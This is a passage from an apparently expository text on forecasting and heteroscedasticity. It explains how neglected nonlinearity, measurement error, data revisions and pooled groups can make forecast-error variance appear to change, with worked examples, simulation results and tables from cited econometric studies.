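Tests for a lasting change in variance have the same weakness. In *Structural Break Tests Robust to Regression Misspecification*, Abi Morshed, Andreou and Boldea (2016) fitted one lag to data that needed four. A nominal 5% test then found a false change in the noise variance in about 12% of samples, even with 1,000 observations. Tests for a change in the coefficients found a false change in 51% to 62% of samples of that length. They recommend also testing the mean and variance of the series itself, which does not require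 choosing lags. On the same data, their test of the series' variance found a false change in 6% to 7% of samples.

Abi Morshed and colleagues then applied both approaches to growth in American unemployment and interest rates around the mid-1980s, when many economists believe the economy became less volatile. The regression-based tests detected changes in mean and variance, but the tests on the series themselves detected none. This may be because the regressions had too few lags. The two kinds of test also test for different things, since the noise variance can change without changing the long-run variance of the series if a change in the coefficients offsets it.

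### Thresholds and bilinear models

Blake and Kapetanios (2005), in *Testing for ARCH in the presence of nonlinearity of unknown form*, expected a neglected curve to cause more false rejections than a missing lag. The examples so far suggest why. In a linear model with normal noise and a missing lag, the correlation between squared residuals is the square of the correlation between the residuals. In Maki and Ota's example with a missing second lag, the residuals have a correlation of about 0.23, so the squared residuals have a correlation of about 0.05. In the straight-line demand model, the residuals have a slightly lower correlation of 0.21, but the squared residuals have a correlation of 0.25.

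To measure the damage, Blake and Kapetanios simulated several kinds of nonlinear series with constant noise, fitted a linear autoregression to each and applied Engle's test at a nominal 5%. One kind was a threshold model, in which the response to the last value depends on whether that value was above or below zero:

yₜ = γ₁yₜ₋₁ + εₜ if yₜ₋₁ < 0, and yₜ = γ₂yₜ₋₁ + εₜ otherwise.

With coefficients of 0.1 and 0.5, the model is nearly linear, and the test rejected in 5.5% of samples of 200 observations. The rejection rate rose to 25.8% with coefficients of −0.3 and 0.9, and to 48.7% with −0.8 and 0.9, the strongest threshold effect tried.

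The other main case was a bilinear model, in which the response to the last value depends on the last shock:

yₜ = ζεₜ₋₁yₜ₋₁ + εₜ.

A large shock followed by a large response looks much like a burst of volatility. The test rejected 8% of the time with ζ = 0.1 and 77.7% of the time with ζ = 0.3.

The authors chose these coefficients for illustration, and real series may be less extreme. They therefore also simulated two models that earlier researchers had estimated from data. The test rejected in 11.3% of samples from a threshold model of American economic growth and in 19.2% of samples from a model of Canada's real exchange rate. These rates are well below those for the strong threshold and bilinear models, but two to four times the test's nominal rate.

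Their remedy is to fit the mean flexibly before testing for ARCH, so that the residuals contain little besides noise. They tried adding squares, cubes and products of the lagged values to the regression, and separately tried adding radial basis functions, which are bell-shaped curves centred on points in the data. They added these curves in order of how much each one alone reduces the unexplained variance. In both cases they used the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra terms, to choose how many terms to keep. They then applied Engle's test to the new residuals.

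The table gives the percentage of samples of 200 observations in which each version of the test rejected constant variance. The column for recursive residuals uses Lumsdaine and Ng's remedy.

| Simulated data | Linear fit | Linear fit with recursive residuals | Polynomial fit | Radial basis fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, constant noise | 4.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Strong threshold, constant noise | 48.7 | 26.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
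| Bilinear with ζ = 0.3, constant noise | 77.7 | 17.3 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Linear, ARCH coefficient 0.1 | 25.5 | 20.4 | 17.5 | 17.6 |
| Linear, ARCH coefficient 0.5 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 88.7 | 87.4 |

The flexible fits almost eliminate the false rejections. The bilinear model still causes a few too many, because the last shock is not among the variables available to the flexible fit. Adding the last residual as a stand-in for the shock lowers the false rejection rate to 3–5%, but also makes real ARCH harder to detect. With an ARCH coefficient of 0.5, the rejection rate falls to 71–82%.

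Even without that addition, the flexible fit reduces the test's rate of correct rejections. The reduction is small when ARCH is strong and the sample has 200 observations, but nearly a third when ARCH is weak. It is also larger in short samples. With 100 observations and a coefficient of 0.5, the polynomial lowers the rate from 70% to 49%.

Maki and Ota later obtained similar results with other designs. In one threshold model, the coefficient on the last value was 0.7 above zero and −0.5 below. In samples of 250 observations, the usual test rejected 37.3% of the time after a linear fit and 4.0% after a second-order polynomial. With 500 observations, the rate after the linear fit rose to 65.8%. False rejections become more frequent as the sample grows because the gap between a straight line and a bent one does not shrink.

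A second-order polynomial was not always flexible enough. When the coefficient depended on whether the series had just risen or fallen, the test with 500 observations still rejected 15% of the time using a second-order polynomial, compared with 9% using a third-order polynomial and 96% using a linear fit. For the series that needed two lags, a third-order polynomial that left out the second lag still gave false rejections in 9.7% of samples of 250. Maki and Ota also tried kernel regression, which estimates the mean at each point by averaging nearby observations. The results depended heavily on the width of the range being averaged, and Maki and Ota preferred the third-order polynomial.

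### Real exchange rates

Blake and Kapetanios also applied their tests to about four decades of quarterly real exchange rates, which are market rates adjusted for price levels in the two countries. They fitted an autoregression with up to four lags to the changes in each rate, then counted the series for which the tests rejected constant variance at the 5% level.

| Home currency | Number of series | Linear fit | Polynomial fit | Radial basis fit |
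|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yen | 39 | 18 | 10 | 9 |
| US dollar | 22 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Deutsche Mark | 22 | 12 | 5 | 4 |

They conclude that many of the original rejections were spurious. Lower power could explain some of the fall in rejections. If all the yen rates had weak ARCH, losing a third of the rejections would leave about 12 of the 18. The actual fall is larger, which supports their conclusion. However, the 39 rates are not independent evidence, because rates that share a home currency tend to move together.

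Some individual results are harder to interpret. For the yen against Indonesia's currency, the p-value (the probability of a statistic at least this large if the variance is constant) was 0.001 after the linear fit, 0.97 after the polynomial and 0.13 after the radial basis fit. Neither flexible fit gave a significant result, but their p-values differ greatly. A flexible curve can pass close to a few extreme quarters that an ARCH model would treat as a burst of high variance, so it may remove real volatility along with the error in the model of the mean. For other currencies, the choice of fit made almost no difference. The German and Swiss rates against the yen gave p-values below 0.01 with every fit.

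### Changing variance mistaken for a curve

Testing first whether the mean is linear can mislead a forecaster, because under ARCH the usual tests reject a linear mean too often. These tests add powers of the last value, such as its square and cube, to an autoregression and check whether their coefficients differ from zero. Their standard errors assume that the noise variance is constant. Under ARCH the variance is highest after extreme values, which also have the most influence on the coefficients of the squares and cubes. The estimates therefore vary much more between samples than the standard errors imply.

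*The Spurious Effect of ARCH Errors on Linearity Tests* reports how often linearity tests reject on simulated ARCH series whose mean is always zero. With an ARCH coefficient of 0.1 and 500 observations, three common tests with a nominal size of 5% rejected linearity in 11% to 14% of samples. With a coefficient of 0.4, they rejected it in 42% to 55% of samples, rising to 61% to 80% with 5,000 observations. Hurn and Becker (2007), in *Testing for nonlinearity in mean in the presence of heteroskedasticity*, also found that most popular tests reject linearity too often when the variance changes. A significant result in a nonlinearity test is therefore poor evidence that the noise variance is constant.

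Standard errors that allow for unequal variances only partly reduce the linearity test's false rejections. In *The Spurious Effect of ARCH Errors on Linearity Tests*, the best of them still gave 12% to 16% false rejections with a coefficient of 0.4 and 500 observations. A wild bootstrap, which creates artificial samples by multiplying each residual by a random number while keeping it at its original date, lowered the rate to 8%. Estimating the mean and an ARCH variance together by maximum likelihood gave 5% to 7%. In samples of the same length, this joint method also detected real curves 63% to 88% of the time, compared with 31% to 62% for the bootstrap. However, the simulated noise was ARCH, which favours a method that assumes it.

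Breaks cause the same confusion. Perron and Yamamoto found that ignoring a rise in the noise variance caused false positives in a standard test for shifts in the mean, unless the rise came early in the sample. It also made real shifts harder to detect. Testing for shifts in the mean while allowing for a change in variance, and vice versa, largely removed both problems. In those simulations, though, they specified the number of breaks to allow for, which a forecaster would not normally know.

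A linearity test should detect a neglected curve more easily than an ARCH test. Blake and Kapetanios cite a proof that, in large samples, the ARCH test has zero efficiency relative to a standard linearity test for detecting such a curve. So if the ARCH test rejects strongly and a linearity test that allows for changing variance does not reject, a neglected curve in the tested variables is an unlikely explanation. A missing variable or a break in the mean could still be responsible.

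## Error in the recorded outcome or predictors

A forecaster can have the right model but inaccurate data. Thermometers drift, surveys reach only a sample of households, and statistical agencies revise their published estimates. Errors in the data usually change the size of forecast errors. Whether they also make the variance differ between dates or cases depends on how they arise and whether they are in the outcome or the predictors.

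### Errors in the outcome

Suppose the true outcome is y and the recorded outcome is y + e, where the recording error e has mean zero and variance δ² and is independent of everything else. A forecaster with the right model then has errors of variance σ² + δ² when judged against the record. The blog post *simulation to understand measurement error in regression* (2024) explains that the recording error does not bias regression coefficients because it adds to the noise.

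If σ² is constant, the error variance σ² + δ² changes only when the quality of the record changes. Many official figures are survey averages, and if the agency interviews n households at random, δ² = s²/n, where s² is the variance between households. Suppose s² = 100, σ² = 1 and the agency cuts its sample from 400 households to 100. Then δ² rises from 0.25 to 1, and the error variance rises from 1.25 to 2. The residuals become more variable in the month of the cut, although households behave as before.

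Whether the forecaster's intervals should also widen depends on whether the target is the published figure or the true value. A trader whose contract pays out on the published figure needs the full variance, so the 95% interval after the cut is ±2.77. A utility that has to meet actual demand needs an interval for true demand, which is still ±1.96. If it estimates the variance from residuals, its interval will be 41% too wide. Correcting this means subtracting s²/n from the estimate, which requires the sample size and the spread of the answers. *Data revisions and real-time forecasting* (Clements and Galvão, 2019) draws a similar distinction for economic statistics, where the best method depends partly on whether the target is an early release or the fully revised value.

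### Errors in a predictor

Now let the outcome be accurate, with y = A + Bx + noise, but let the forecaster see w = x + u instead of x. The error u has variance δ² and is independent of x and of the noise. By the law of total variance, with the true x as the unobserved variable,

Var(y | w) = σ² + B²Var(x | w).

The added term depends on how uncertain the forecaster remains about x after seeing w. It varies only if some readings are more informative than others.

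If x and u are both normal, all readings are equally informative. Let x have variance v. Then

Var(x | w) = vδ²/(v + δ²),

which does not contain w. With v = 1 and δ² = 0.25 it is 0.2. With B = 2 and σ² = 1, the error variance is therefore 1.8 at every reading, compared with 1 for a forecaster who knows x. So measurement error in a predictor need not cause heteroscedasticity, however large it is.

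An unusually high reading is probably high partly because of error, so the best guess of x moves by only v/(v + δ²) = 0.8 for each unit of w. A regression of y on w therefore has a slope of 1.6 instead of 2. As with the missing humidity gauge, this is the right slope for forecasting.

The slope of 1.6 is best only while the instrument stays the same. If the thermometer deteriorates and δ² rises to 1, the best slope falls to 1 and the error variance rises to 3. A utility that keeps the old slope will have an average squared error of 3.72, with the extra 0.72 coming from the wrong slope.

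A predictor can also be measured more accurately for some cases than for others at the same date. *A Note on the Estimation of Linear Regression Models*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, considers predictors that are estimated from samples of different sizes, such as average incomes in large and small towns. The standard correction for a shrunken slope assumes that all observations have the same error variance. The note finds that using the mean of the different variances still gives a consistent estimate, one that approaches the true slope as the sample grows. Nghiem and Potgieter (2025), in *A Linear Errors-in-Variables Model with Unknown Heteroscedastic Measurement Errors*, treat the harder case in which the variances are unknown, and their method relies partly on the true predictors having a skewed distribution. Neither slope estimate is enough to set the width of a forecast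 interval, because a forecast is less certain for a town with a small sample than for one with a large sample.

### When the readings are not normal

Suppose that x is 1 on days when a large factory is running and 0 when it is closed, that both are equally common, and that running the factory adds 2 to demand. The utility has only a noisy signal, w = x + u, where u is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability p that the factory is running is

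p = 1/(1 + e^(2 − 4w)),

and Var(x | w) = p(1 − p). If σ² = 1, the error variance is 1 + 4p(1 − p).

| Signal w | Probability that the factory is running | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.02 | 1.07 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.42 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 1.07 |

A signal of 1.5 almost identifies the predictor's true value, but a signal of 0.5 leaves it uncertain, so the error variance is nearly twice as large at 0.5. This happens even though the noise and the measurement error both have constant variance and the true relation is a straight line.

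The conditional mean given w is 2p, which is S-shaped. A straight line fitted to the signals would be w + 0.5, so at w = 2 it forecasts 2.5 when expected demand is 2.0. Measurement error has made the linear model misspecified, and the squared gap between the forecast and expected demand adds to the changes in variance.

For normal measurement error and any distribution of x, a general formula covers both examples:

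Var(x | w) = δ² + δ⁴ × (second derivative of log p(w)),

where p(w) is now the density of the recorded values. The result is constant only if log p(w) is a quadratic, which means that the recorded values are normal. A histogram of the readings is therefore a useful check. In the factory example it would have an unusually flat top instead of a normal bell shape, and the variance is highest at its centre.

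### Curved relationships and the slope rule

A thermometer reading scatters around the true temperature, and statisticians call this classical error. With a good weather forecast, tomorrow's true temperature scatters around the forecast instead. Statisticians call this Berkson error, after the statistician Joseph Berkson.

Under classical error, the recorded value is w = x + u, where u is independent of the true value x, so recorded values vary more than true values. Under Berkson error, x = w + u, where u is independent of w, so true values vary more. For example, if temperature has variance 1 and its forecasts have Berkson error with variance 0.25, the forecasts have variance 0.75. Berkson error does not shrink the slope of a straight line, because the expected value of x given w is w. It adds the same amount, B²δ², to the error variance at every w, where B is the slope and δ² is the variance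 of u.

With a curved mean, however, even Berkson error causes heteroscedasticity. For a small error u,

m(w + u) ≈ m(w) + m′(w)u,

where m′(w) is the slope of the curve at w. Only u is random once w is known, so

added variance ≈ m′(w)² × δ².

A one-degree error in temperature barely changes the demand forecast where the curve of demand against temperature is flat, but changes it a great deal where the curve is steep.

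For the utility's demand curve the calculation can be exact. Substituting x = w + u into x + 0.5(x² − 1) gives

m(w) + (1 + w)u + 0.5u².

If u is normal with variance 0.25, the middle term has variance (1 + w)² × 0.25, the last term has variance 0.03, and the two are uncorrelated.

| Forecast temperature w | Slope of the curve | Added variance | Total error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0.28 | 1.28 |
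| −1 | 0 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.03 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.28 | 3.28 |

The total variance at w = 2 is almost the same as the 3.25 from fitting a straight line, but at w = −2 it is far smaller. If a utility ignores the uncertainty in the weather forecast and uses ±1.96, its intervals will cover demand on only about 72% of days with a weather forecast of 2. Its demand forecasts will also be slightly too low at every temperature, by 0.125, the average of 0.5u².

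The added variance also depends on how far ahead the temperature is forecast. If the temperature forecast has an error variance of 0.04 for tomorrow and 0.25 for next week, the added variance at w = 2 is 0.36 for tomorrow and 2.28 for next week. When w = −1, the horizon makes hardly any difference.

With classical error, the slope rule applies at the best guess of x instead of at w. If temperature is normal with variance 1 and the thermometer's error has variance 0.25, a reading of 2 means an expected temperature of 1.6, with a variance of 0.2. The added variance is 1.37. Expected demand is 2.48, below the 3.5 that the true curve gives at x = 2, so a utility that knows the true curve should not apply it directly to the readings.

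### Errors in lagged values

When a model predicts a series from its own past, a recording error enters twice, as part of today's outcome and as part of tomorrow's predictor. Let the true series follow xₜ = γxₜ₋₁ + εₜ, and let the record be wₜ = xₜ + uₜ, where the uₜ are independent with variance δ². Substituting wₜ − uₜ for xₜ gives

wₜ = γwₜ₋₁ + εₜ + uₜ − γuₜ₋₁.

The last three terms together have variance σ² + (1 + γ²)δ². Neighbouring values have covariance −γδ², because uₜ₋₁ appears in both, and values further apart are uncorrelated. A moving average, aₜ − θaₜ₋₁, has the same pattern if the aₜ are uncorrelated, with variance V, and

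V(1 + θ²) = σ² + (1 + γ²)δ² and Vθ = γδ².

The recorded series is therefore an ARMA process, which combines an autoregression with a moving average of past shocks.

With γ = 0.8 and σ² = δ² = 1, the solution is θ = 0.34 and V = 2.37, so the best one-step forecast of the record has an error variance of 2.37 at every date. Recording error in the next figure accounts for 1 of this, leaving a variance of 1.37 against the true next value. If the forecaster fits a first-order autoregression to the record, the coefficient shrinks from 0.8 to 0.59 and the residual variance is 2.47. Neighbouring residuals have a correlation of −0.11, which suggests that the model is incomplete, but their variance is constant.

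Zhang and Yi (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Error-Contaminated Time Series Data under Autoregressive Models*, derive this shrinkage and also study errors that multiply the true value. If the record is the true value times a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation k, its variance given the past is

v + k²(v + m²),

where m and v are now the mean and variance of the next true value. This variance grows with the expected level. With k = 0.1 and v = 1, it is 1.5 when the expected value is 7 and 2.7 when it is 13. A proportional recording error therefore makes forecast errors heteroscedastic even if the true series has constant noise. It can also shrink the coefficient severely when the series is far from zero. If the true series has a mean of 10, a coefficient of 0.8 and noise of variance 1, errors of only 10% reduce the fitted coefficient to 0.58.

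Zhang and Yi applied their method to COVID-19 death rates in the four most populous Canadian provinces in 2020. Official counts missed many people without symptoms, limited testing delayed the detection of others, and incubation periods varied. Allowing for measurement error gave rather different estimates and forecasts. But Zhang and Yi had to assume the form and size of the error, so their results show how sensitive the forecasts were to that assumed error without establishing its actual size.

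### Data revisions

Official economic statistics are the most thoroughly studied case of measurement error that changes with time. An agency publishes an early estimate of last quarter's consumption, for example, and revises it as more information arrives. A forecaster's data therefore combine figures from ten years ago that have been revised many times with unrevised figures for last quarter. According to Clements and Galvão, forecasters conventionally fit the model to the latest vintage of the data and ignore these differences. This sometimes makes both the forecasts and the estimates of their uncertainty less accurate.

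Suppose that, in the autoregression with γ = 0.8 and σ² = 1, the first release of each figure has an error of variance 1, which revisions eventually remove. A forecaster who fits the model to old, fully revised data finds the right coefficient and a residual variance of 1. To forecast next quarter, the forecaster multiplies the newest figure, a first release, by 0.8. The error in that figure adds 0.64 × 1 to the variance of the forecast error, which becomes 1.64. A nominal 95% interval of ±1.96 then contains the true outcome only 87% of the time. The forecaster can't detect this from the residuals, because they come from fully revised data and the forecast uses a first release.

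The forecaster can do better by giving the newest figure less weight. The quarter before last also provides a forecast of last quarter's true value, 0.8xₜ₋₁, with an error variance of 1. Averaging this forecast with the first release halves the error variance of the estimate of xₜ, and the variance of the next forecast error falls from 1.64 to 1.32. If a revision then cuts the newest figure's error variance to 0.25, the lowest possible variance falls to 1.13. The variance of the forecast error therefore depends on the publication calendar. A filter whose error variance changes with the age of each figure does these calculations automatically.

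The alternatives that Clements and Galvão list include modelling the revisions explicitly and fitting the model only to largely unrevised data. In the second approach, the predictors used for fitting are about as unreliable as the one used for the forecast, so the estimated coefficients are suitable for early figures.

Clements and Galvão's earlier paper, *Data Revisions and Real-time Probabilistic Forecasting of Macroeconomic Variables* (2017), examined density forecasts when the noise variance also changes over time. It showed that a simple method forecasters had used to allow for revisions in point forecasts in principle improves density forecasts too. The size of the expected improvement depends on the nature of the revisions.

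### Estimating the error in each release

A forecaster needs to know the error variance of each release to weight recent figures properly, but nobody observes the true value. Many researchers treat the final release as the truth, which understates the error if the final release is itself inaccurate.

Kapetanios and Yates (2004), in *Estimating time-variation in measurement error from data revisions*, instead model the statistical agency. They imagine that it conducts a series of independent surveys of the same quantity. The first survey has an error variance of δ₀², and the variance of each later survey is 1 + i times that of the one before, so new information gradually dries up if i is positive. After each survey the agency publishes the best weighted average of all the results so far. After n further surveys, the published figure has an error variance of

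δ₀² × i(1 + i)ⁿ/((1 + i)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

When the agency uses the best weights, the variance of the revision between two releases equals the fall in error variance between them, so we can learn about errors from revisions alone. Kapetanios and Yates calculate the variance of the revisions between every pair of releases and choose the δ₀² and i that best fit these variances.

They applied the method to British data published between 1985 and 2001, with around 45 releases of each figure. The first release of quarterly growth in private consumption had an estimated error variance of 0.000071, or a standard deviation of 0.84 percentage points. Average growth was only about 0.6% a quarter, so it was hard to tell from a first release whether consumption had grown quickly or slowly. The error variance for imports was almost six times as large.

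With i estimated at 0.011 for consumption, the formula implies that the second release halves the error variance and that about 10% of it remains after the tenth. The figures for the second and tenth releases depend heavily on the assumption that i is constant. When Kapetanios and Yates let it vary, the estimate for the first release hardly changed, but the second survey became much less informative than the first. The second release would then remove only about a fifth of the error variance. They also modelled an agency that weights all surveys equally, and the estimates for the first few releases were again similar.

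The method cannot work for series that agencies never revise, such as Britain's retail prices index, because the lack of revisions may only mean that no new information arrives.

Kapetanios and Yates then forecast consumption growth with autoregressions of one to four lags, using the estimates to give less weight to poorly measured figures. They compared these forecasts for 1988–98 with those from ordinary autoregressions, estimating both models from earlier data only.

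| Lags in the model | Reduction in mean squared error | Diebold–Mariano statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | 2.46 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 2.48 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 1.55 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 1.73 |

The Diebold–Mariano statistic tests whether two sets of forecasts differ in accuracy by more than chance would explain, and values above 1.96 are significant at the 5% level. Only 4 of the 12 statistics that Kapetanios and Yates report exceed this value, counting each half of the period separately, although they write that most do. The adjusted forecasts were nonetheless more accurate in all 12 comparisons.

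There was little room for larger gains with consumption growth, because its past values hardly predict it. The coefficient in the one-lag model was −0.06, with a standard error of 0.12, so shrinking it further towards zero could not change the forecasts much. A more persistent series with equally poor early figures should benefit more. The comparison covers only point forecasts, so it does not show how much better the intervals would have been.

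### Errors that remove signal

Kapetanios and Yates assume that the agency publishes averages of survey results and does no forecasting of its own. Early releases should then vary more than later ones, because they contain more noise. But Nalewaik (2008), in *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression*, shows that initial estimates of growth in American gross domestic product (GDP) have less variance than the revised ones.

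Nalewaik's explanation is that agencies lack information about much of the economy. Many services have no usable quarterly data, so statisticians interpolate annual totals or extend past trends. The resulting figures are too smooth. If the agency's information is Z, the published figure is

y_pub = E[y | Z] + e = y − ζ + e,

where e is added noise and ζ is the part of the truth that the agency's information misses. Since ζ is uncorrelated with E[y | Z],

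Var(y_pub) = Var(y) − Var(ζ) + Var(e).

Added noise raises the variance of the published series, and missing signal lowers it.

The two kinds of error have opposite effects on the measured variance of forecast errors. Suppose that forecast errors against the true values have variance 1. If the agency adds noise of variance 0.3, the errors against the published figures have variance 1.3. If the agency misses a component of variance 0.3 that the forecaster also could not have predicted, the errors against the published figures have variance 0.7. In the second case, an interval based on the published figures would be ±1.64, which is too narrow for the true values. Nalewaik concludes that true errors in forecasts of the economy are larger on average than the measured ones.

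To judge how much signal is missing, Nalewaik compares GDP with gross domestic income (GDI), which measures the same total from data on incomes instead of spending. With perfect measurement the two growth rates would be equal. The correlation between their quarterly growth rates was 0.93 before 1984 and 0.68 afterwards. If neither contains added noise, the variance of true growth is at least

Var(GDP) + Var(GDI) − Cov(GDP, GDI).

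On this calculation, GDP growth captured at most 70% of the variance of true growth after 1984. The assumption of no noise is extreme, but relaxing it lowers the bound. Regressions on stock prices suggested that about a quarter of the variance of GDP growth was noise, which gives a bound of 64%. The true share could be lower still, since both measures may miss some of the same activity.

Regressions of output growth on stock and bond prices give further evidence that GDP lacks signal. The coefficients will be too small if asset prices reflect activity that the statistics miss, which is an exception to the usual rule that errors in the outcome do not bias coefficients. The coefficients increased when Nalewaik replaced early GDP estimates with later ones, and again when GDI replaced GDP.

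The measured variance of growth dropped sharply after 1984. Some of the drop could in principle have occurred because the statistics captured less of the true variation, although the missing share would have had to rise a great deal to explain most of it. Using only the latest vintage can also mislead, because it combines heavily revised old figures with recent ones that have had little revision. The series will seem to become less volatile towards the end if early releases miss some of the true variation, and more volatile if they contain added noise.

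Revisions of a given size can result from either kind of error, but the remedies differ. A forecaster should reduce the weight on a noisy first release. If the release is already the best estimate given the agency's information, and the forecaster knows nothing more, the forecaster should give it full weight. Its error is then Berkson error, which leaves the coefficient unchanged but raises the variance of the forecast error.

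### Testing for changing variance with mismeasured predictors

Most tests for heteroscedasticity fit a regression, then check whether the size of the residuals depends on the predictors. The Breusch–Pagan test regresses the squared residuals on the predictors, White's test adds the predictors' squares and products, and the Glejser test uses absolute residuals instead of squared ones. If a predictor is measured with error, these tests can find heteroscedasticity where there is none or miss it where it exists.

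In the factory example, the error variance changes with the signal even though the noise variance is constant. If a test rejects constant variance, the result is correct for the forecaster's errors given w, and an interval depends on the variance of those errors. But an analyst would be wrong to conclude that demand itself was more variable on some days.

Correcting the slope for measurement error can also cause a false alarm. Econometricians often use instrumental variables, a method that recovers the true slope using another variable unrelated to the measurement error. In the normal example with B = 2, the corrected slope is 2, but the best slope for predicting y from w is 1.6. The average squared residual from y − A − 2w is therefore 1.8 when w is at its mean and 2.44 when w is 2 away from it, although both the noise variance and Var(y | w) are constant. Song and Yuan (2026), in *Testing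 Heteroskedasticity Under Measurement Error*, cite simulations by Wallentin and Ågren in which White's test, applied to such residuals and the recorded predictor, rejected constant variance far too often.

In *Solutions*, a note in *Econometric Theory*, Wooldridge (1996) analysed the usual tests in large samples. According to Song and Yuan, the note shows that the standard theory for these statistics no longer applies once the predictors contain error, and that new results require additional conditions. The usual chi-squared critical values may therefore be wrong. They remain valid when the true predictor, its error and the noise are all normal and the analyst uses ordinary least squares, because the regression on w then meets all the standard assumptions.

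Measurement error can also hide real heteroscedasticity. If the noise variance is cx, where c is a constant, its average given w is cE(x | w), which rises more slowly with w than cx does with x. The term B²Var(x | w) adds variance that does not depend on c. Error in the outcome only adds a constant to the variance.

Alıca, Açıkgöz and colleagues measured the loss for six tests in *Comparison of performances of heteroskedasticity tests under measurement error* (2025), using 10,000 simulated samples for each design. The table gives the percentage of 200-observation samples in which the Glejser test, at the 5% level, detected a noise variance proportional to x.

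| Size of the measurement error | Error in the predictor | Error in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 88 |
| Small | 83 | 88 |
| Medium | 68 | 87 |
| Large | 48 | 85 |

When the noise variance was proportional to x², the test still detected the changing variance in 94% of samples with a large error in the predictor. In samples of 30, it detected the weaker pattern only 18% of the time with perfect data and 10% of the time with a large error in the predictor. The Glejser and Breusch–Pagan tests were generally among the best of the six. Alıca and colleagues simulated only data with a changing noise variance, so they did not measure false alarms.

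Song and Yuan propose a test of whether the noise variance depends on the true predictor, x. If it does not, the squared noise is uncorrelated with every function of x, including sine and cosine waves of any frequency. The test estimates these correlations and rejects constant variance if they are too large. Because the data contain only readings of x with measurement error, the test uses deconvolution, which weights the readings so that the effect of the error cancels on average. The test gets its critical values from a bootstrap that multiplies each observation's contribution by a random number.

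The test assumes that the observations are independent, that only one predictor contains error, and that this error is independent of the true value. The analyst must also know the form of the conditional mean and either know the distribution of the error or have a repeat reading for each case. Most time series violate the assumption of independent observations, so the test is better suited to forecasts across households or fields than across dates.

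In simulations with a linear mean and at least 500 observations, the test, at a nominal 5% level, rejected constant variance in 4% to 7% of samples when the variance was in fact constant. With 500 observations, it detected a variance that increased with the distance of x from zero in over 99% of samples, and one that oscillated with x in 88% to 98%. Having to estimate the error distribution from repeat readings made little difference.

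Song and Yuan first applied the test to corn yields and soil nitrogen in Iowa. The nitrogen figures contain error because researchers analyse only a small soil sample from each plot. Most of the p-values lay between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the assumed error distribution and the amount of smoothing. Song and Yuan treat this as evidence of heteroscedasticity at the 10% level, but the evidence is weak, and few of the results are significant at the 5% level.

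Their other application used the 2023 US Consumer Expenditure Survey to relate the share of household spending on each of five categories to the logarithm of total spending. They treated total spending in the next quarter as a repeat measurement. This is questionable because spending can really change between quarters, and the method counts any such change as measurement error. For transportation, the p-values were 0.015 or lower in all three quarters they tested. Recreation gave a significant result in only one quarter, and food, clothing and health care gave none.

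The transportation result may come from the straight line in Song and Yuan's model rather than from changing noise. They point out that earlier research by Hausman, Newey and Powell found a curved relationship between transportation's share and the logarithm of total spending. Leaving out that curve could have produced the rejection even if the noise variance was constant.

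## Unlike groups treated as one

A forecaster with accurate data may still combine customers, firms or periods that behave differently. The groups can differ in their means, in their response to a predictor and in their noise variance. Factories use more electricity than households, heat raises electricity use more in homes with air conditioning than in homes without it, and some customers' use is more erratic than others'.

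### One customer of unknown type

Suppose that a household's daily demand has mean 10 and variance 4, and a factory's has mean 20 and variance 9. A utility has to forecast one customer's demand without knowing the customer's type. If a share p of customers are households, the law of total variance gives

variance = [4p + 9(1 − p)] + 100p(1 − p).

The part in square brackets is the within-group variance, the average of the two groups' variances. The rest is the between-group variance, which arises because the utility does not know which mean applies. It equals the squared difference between the means, 10², times p(1 − p).

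| Share of households | Within-group variance | Between-group variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Half | 6.5 | 25 | 31.5 |
| Nine tenths | 4.5 | 9 | 13.5 |
| All | 4 | 0 | 4 |

With equal shares of households and factories, about four fifths of the variance comes from not knowing the type. If the utility learns each customer's type, only the within-group part remains, and the error variance is 4 for a household and 9 for a factory. The average is 6.5, but no customer has that error variance. As with the wind report, better information makes the errors smaller and also makes them heteroscedastic.

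The total variance can be correct and still give a poor interval, because a mixture of two groups is not normal. When households make up nine tenths of the mixture, the mean is 11 and the usual 95% interval runs from 3.8 to 18.2. If demand is normal within each group, this interval contains the demand of almost every household but of only 27% of factories, so overall coverage is 93%.

A customer's history also helps to identify the type. Suppose the two types are equally common, and demand within each type is normal and independent from day to day. After a reading of 10, the customer is almost certainly a household, and the variance for the next day is 4.3. After a reading of 15, the probability of a factory is only 79%, and the variance for the next day is 24.5. So the error variance can depend on the last value even though the noise within each group has constant variance.

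### When the mix changes

If the share of households rises from half to nine tenths, the variance for a randomly chosen customer falls from 31.5 to 13.5. An analyst with only the pooled data might conclude that customers have become more predictable, although neither group has changed.

The variance can rise as the steadier group's share grows. Adding households to a population made up only of factories raises the variance from 9 to a peak of 31.6, when 47.5% of customers are households. The variance then falls towards 4 as the share of households grows further.

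The mean changes too, which can hide the change in variance. When the share of households rises from half to nine tenths, mean demand falls from 15 to 11. A utility that keeps forecasting 15 has an average squared error of 13.5 + 4² = 29.5, only slightly less than before. If the two groups had the same mean, the change in mix would lower the variance only from 6.5 to 4.5.

### Averages over many customers

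Utilities usually care more about total or average demand than about one customer's demand. If the utility draws n customers at random and their demands are independent, the variance of their average demand is the single-customer variance divided by n. With equal shares and 100 customers, the variance of the average is 0.315, of which between-group variance contributes 0.25.

That calculation assumes that the number of households in the sample is random. If a utility knows it serves exactly 50 households and 50 factories, the variance of the average is only 6.5/100 = 0.065. The utility does not need to know which customer is which, because swapping two customers leaves the average unchanged.

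Averaging over more customers does not reduce uncertainty about the mix. Suppose the utility estimates the household share at one half, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Mean demand changes by 10 when the share goes from 0 to 1, so this uncertainty adds 10² × 0.05² = 0.25 to the variance, however many customers there are. With 10,000 customers, the total variance is 0.253, and almost all of it comes from this uncertainty. Noise that customers share, such as the effect of a storm, also remains in the average.

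### Groups that respond differently

Now let customers have the same demand at average temperature but respond differently to heat. Customer i's demand is

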